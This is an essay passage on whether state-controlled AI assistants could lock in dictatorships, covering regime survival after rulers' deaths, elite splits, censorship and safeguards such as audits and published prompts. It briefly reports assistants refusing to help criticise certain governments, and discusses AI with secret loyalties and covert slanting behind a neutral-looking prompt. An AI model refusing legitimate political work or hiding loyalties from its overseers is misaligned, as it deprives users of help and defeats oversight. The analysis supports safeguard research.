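A ruler's death rarely ends a regime, according to *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz's study of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* reports that 87 per cent of the regimes survived through the following year, compared with 43 per cent after all other kinds of exit. Coups are less common in the year of a death, at 6 per cent against 32 per cent (Good Authority). Even in dictatorships built around one person, the regime survives the leader's death about 80 per cent of the time, according to an interview in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023).

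The comparison makes death look safer for regimes than it is. Rulers who live long enough to die in office have often already eliminated their rivals, whereas a coup or civil war is a sign that a regime is in trouble. Still, the 87 per cent figure suggests that Caplan's concern about succession applies mainly to policies and values. A regime can outlast its leader, as Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) explain in *New Data Set*. After Stalin and Mao died, their parties kept power but governed differently.

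A survival rate of 87 per cent is also far too low for permanence. If each ruler governed for 20 years and succession were the only danger, a regime would have about a one in four chance of surviving ten successions, or 200 years. Its chance of surviving fifty successions, or 1,000 years, would be about one in a thousand. To have a 95 per cent chance of lasting that long, it would need a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each succession.

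An assistant could ease a succession by telling the public that the heir is competent and that everyone accepts the choice. But it could not easily stop an heir from changing course once in power, as Khrushchev did when he began dismantling Stalin's system. To prevent that, a ruler would need to live indefinitely or leave an AGI in charge, both of which MacAskill considers possible.

### Elite splits and economic failure

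Ministers and generals often see a government's failures directly, so an assistant would probably influence their opinion of the government less than the public's. An assistant that persuaded most citizens but few officials would therefore do little to prevent a coup.

Discontented officials do not always act. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* argues that leaders can take power in steps, each ambiguous enough that most subordinates find it safest to go along. By the time anyone sees a need to resist, it may be too late. A state-controlled assistant could help such a leader by assuring each official that the others are loyal.

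AI could protect a ruler far better by replacing officials than by persuading them. In an essay that Truex quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that autocrats still need people to carry out their orders, and that those people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. Machines that always obeyed would remove that restraint, whatever the public believed. This argument strongly supports the possibility of lasting dictatorship, but it has little to do with what assistants tell people.

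Economic failure is also difficult to hide. An assistant can blame foreigners for an empty shop, but customers can still see that it is empty. Pan thinks the 2022 protests against China's "zero covid" policy happened because lockdowns had worsened daily life for so many people. By contrast, people may tolerate or even support surveillance if the main effect they notice is less street crime and its mistakes harm only a few.

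Still, hardship does not always bring down a government. North Korea's ruling family has kept power since the 1940s despite great poverty. Isolation can also leave people with little to compare their lives to. But as Caplan's argument about rivals suggests, it can make a country weaker than its neighbours, and foreign defeat has ended even very brutal regimes. An assistant does nothing to prevent an invasion. MacAskill thinks future technology might make countries much easier to defend than to attack, but then the case for a permanent regime depends more on weapons than on beliefs.

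### What a ruler needs to know

A government that deceives its citizens can also mislead its own officials. Yang has shown how repression deprives censorship systems of the examples they need. Roberts found a related problem with DeepSeek, which refused to analyse some Chinese legal documents or analysed them incorrectly. An official who relied on it to review local court cases could make the same mistakes.

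The simplest way for a ruler to reduce the drawbacks of censorship is to censor the public's assistant and give officials an uncensored one, which is feasible because filters are separate from the model. This probably cannot remove the drawbacks entirely. It would create a large group of officials who know what the public does not, much like the informed elite that the ruler in Guriev and Treisman's model must silence or pay off. The ruler would also still not hear the complaints that people were afraid to make.

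### One assistant for many countries

A foreign or corporate assistant could also reduce the variety of political views, even if no government controlled it. Developers usually train a model on feedback from all its users, so Qiu and colleagues worry about one echo chamber that includes everyone. If five million of an assistant's billion users lived in one small country, they would make up only 0.5 per cent of the total. People there might gradually replace their own idea of what makes a government legitimate with the assistant's.

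If one of the more cautious American models in the Oversight Board's audit replaced all other assistants, its refusals to help criticise certain governments would limit political speech in many countries at once, even if no one intended this. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a critical response by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes MacAskill's warning that a dominant culture "tends to entrench itself". A dominant assistant might have a similar effect.

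So far, the worry that assistants might make countries more alike has less evidence behind it than the worry about state control. The conversations that Qiu and colleagues analysed show how varied users' messages were, but not whether countries were becoming more alike. Still, the worry gives democracies, too, a reason to want their own assistants. But a country that replaces one foreign assistant with one national assistant also gives its government more power over the answers.

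### Safeguards

Each of the main safeguards against lock-in would weaken a particular premise of the argument.

| Safeguard | Premise it weakens | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Influence | Users who hear about the results |
| Published system prompts | Influence | Instructions that are complete and genuine |
| Several competing providers | Control | Providers that do not all obey one government |
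| Limits on government instructions | Control | Courts that can overrule the government |

Having several competing providers is probably the most useful safeguard, because it helps against both a controlling state and a dominant foreign company. But China has many competing assistants, and the state regulates all of them. For competition to limit the state's control, at least one popular assistant would have to come from a company that the government could not easily punish, and people would have to use it for ordinary tasks so that they would come across political information without looking for it.

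Legal limits on government instructions would address the problem more directly. A law could bar officials from ordering changes to political answers, require them to publish any such request, and let companies challenge it in court. This could work well in a country with independent judges. A dictatorship would not pass such a law or would ignore it, so a country would need to adopt one before anyone has consolidated power. Even long-established institutions can fail, as they did in Chile, which was a stable democracy until the 1973 coup.

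Publishing system prompts would make it harder to give an assistant secret instructions. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a chatbot was also less persuasive when people could see its instructions. But a government could instead slant the assistant's answers through post-training or filters and publish a neutral-looking prompt.

Audits can detect some of that slant because they test the answers themselves. Researchers abroad can audit a Chinese model, but the Chinese government can keep the results from its citizens. *Here Are The Pathways* also recommends auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, meaning hidden goals that favour a particular person or group. Such audits address the risk of a coup more than the risk of propaganda, and would matter most for AI systems that help run an army or police force.

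These four safeguards do little about inheritance. Libraries and universities in several countries could preserve dated copies of public text from before AI wrote much of it, along with copies of older models. Developers could then train on material that a government later tried to erase, and auditors could see how a model's answers had changed.

MacAskill's proposals in Forethought's *Better Futures* include explicitly temporary commitments. For example, a law giving a government emergency powers over assistants could expire after a year unless parliament renewed it. This would help prevent a short-term measure from leading to a longer hold on power, as long as parliament remained free to refuse renewal.

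International oversight is harder to judge. An international body could inspect assistants that national governments protect, and 80,000 Hours thinks strong institutions may be necessary to manage other global dangers. But Caplan's warning about world government also applies here, because a body with the power to correct every country's assistants could impose the same political answers on all of them.
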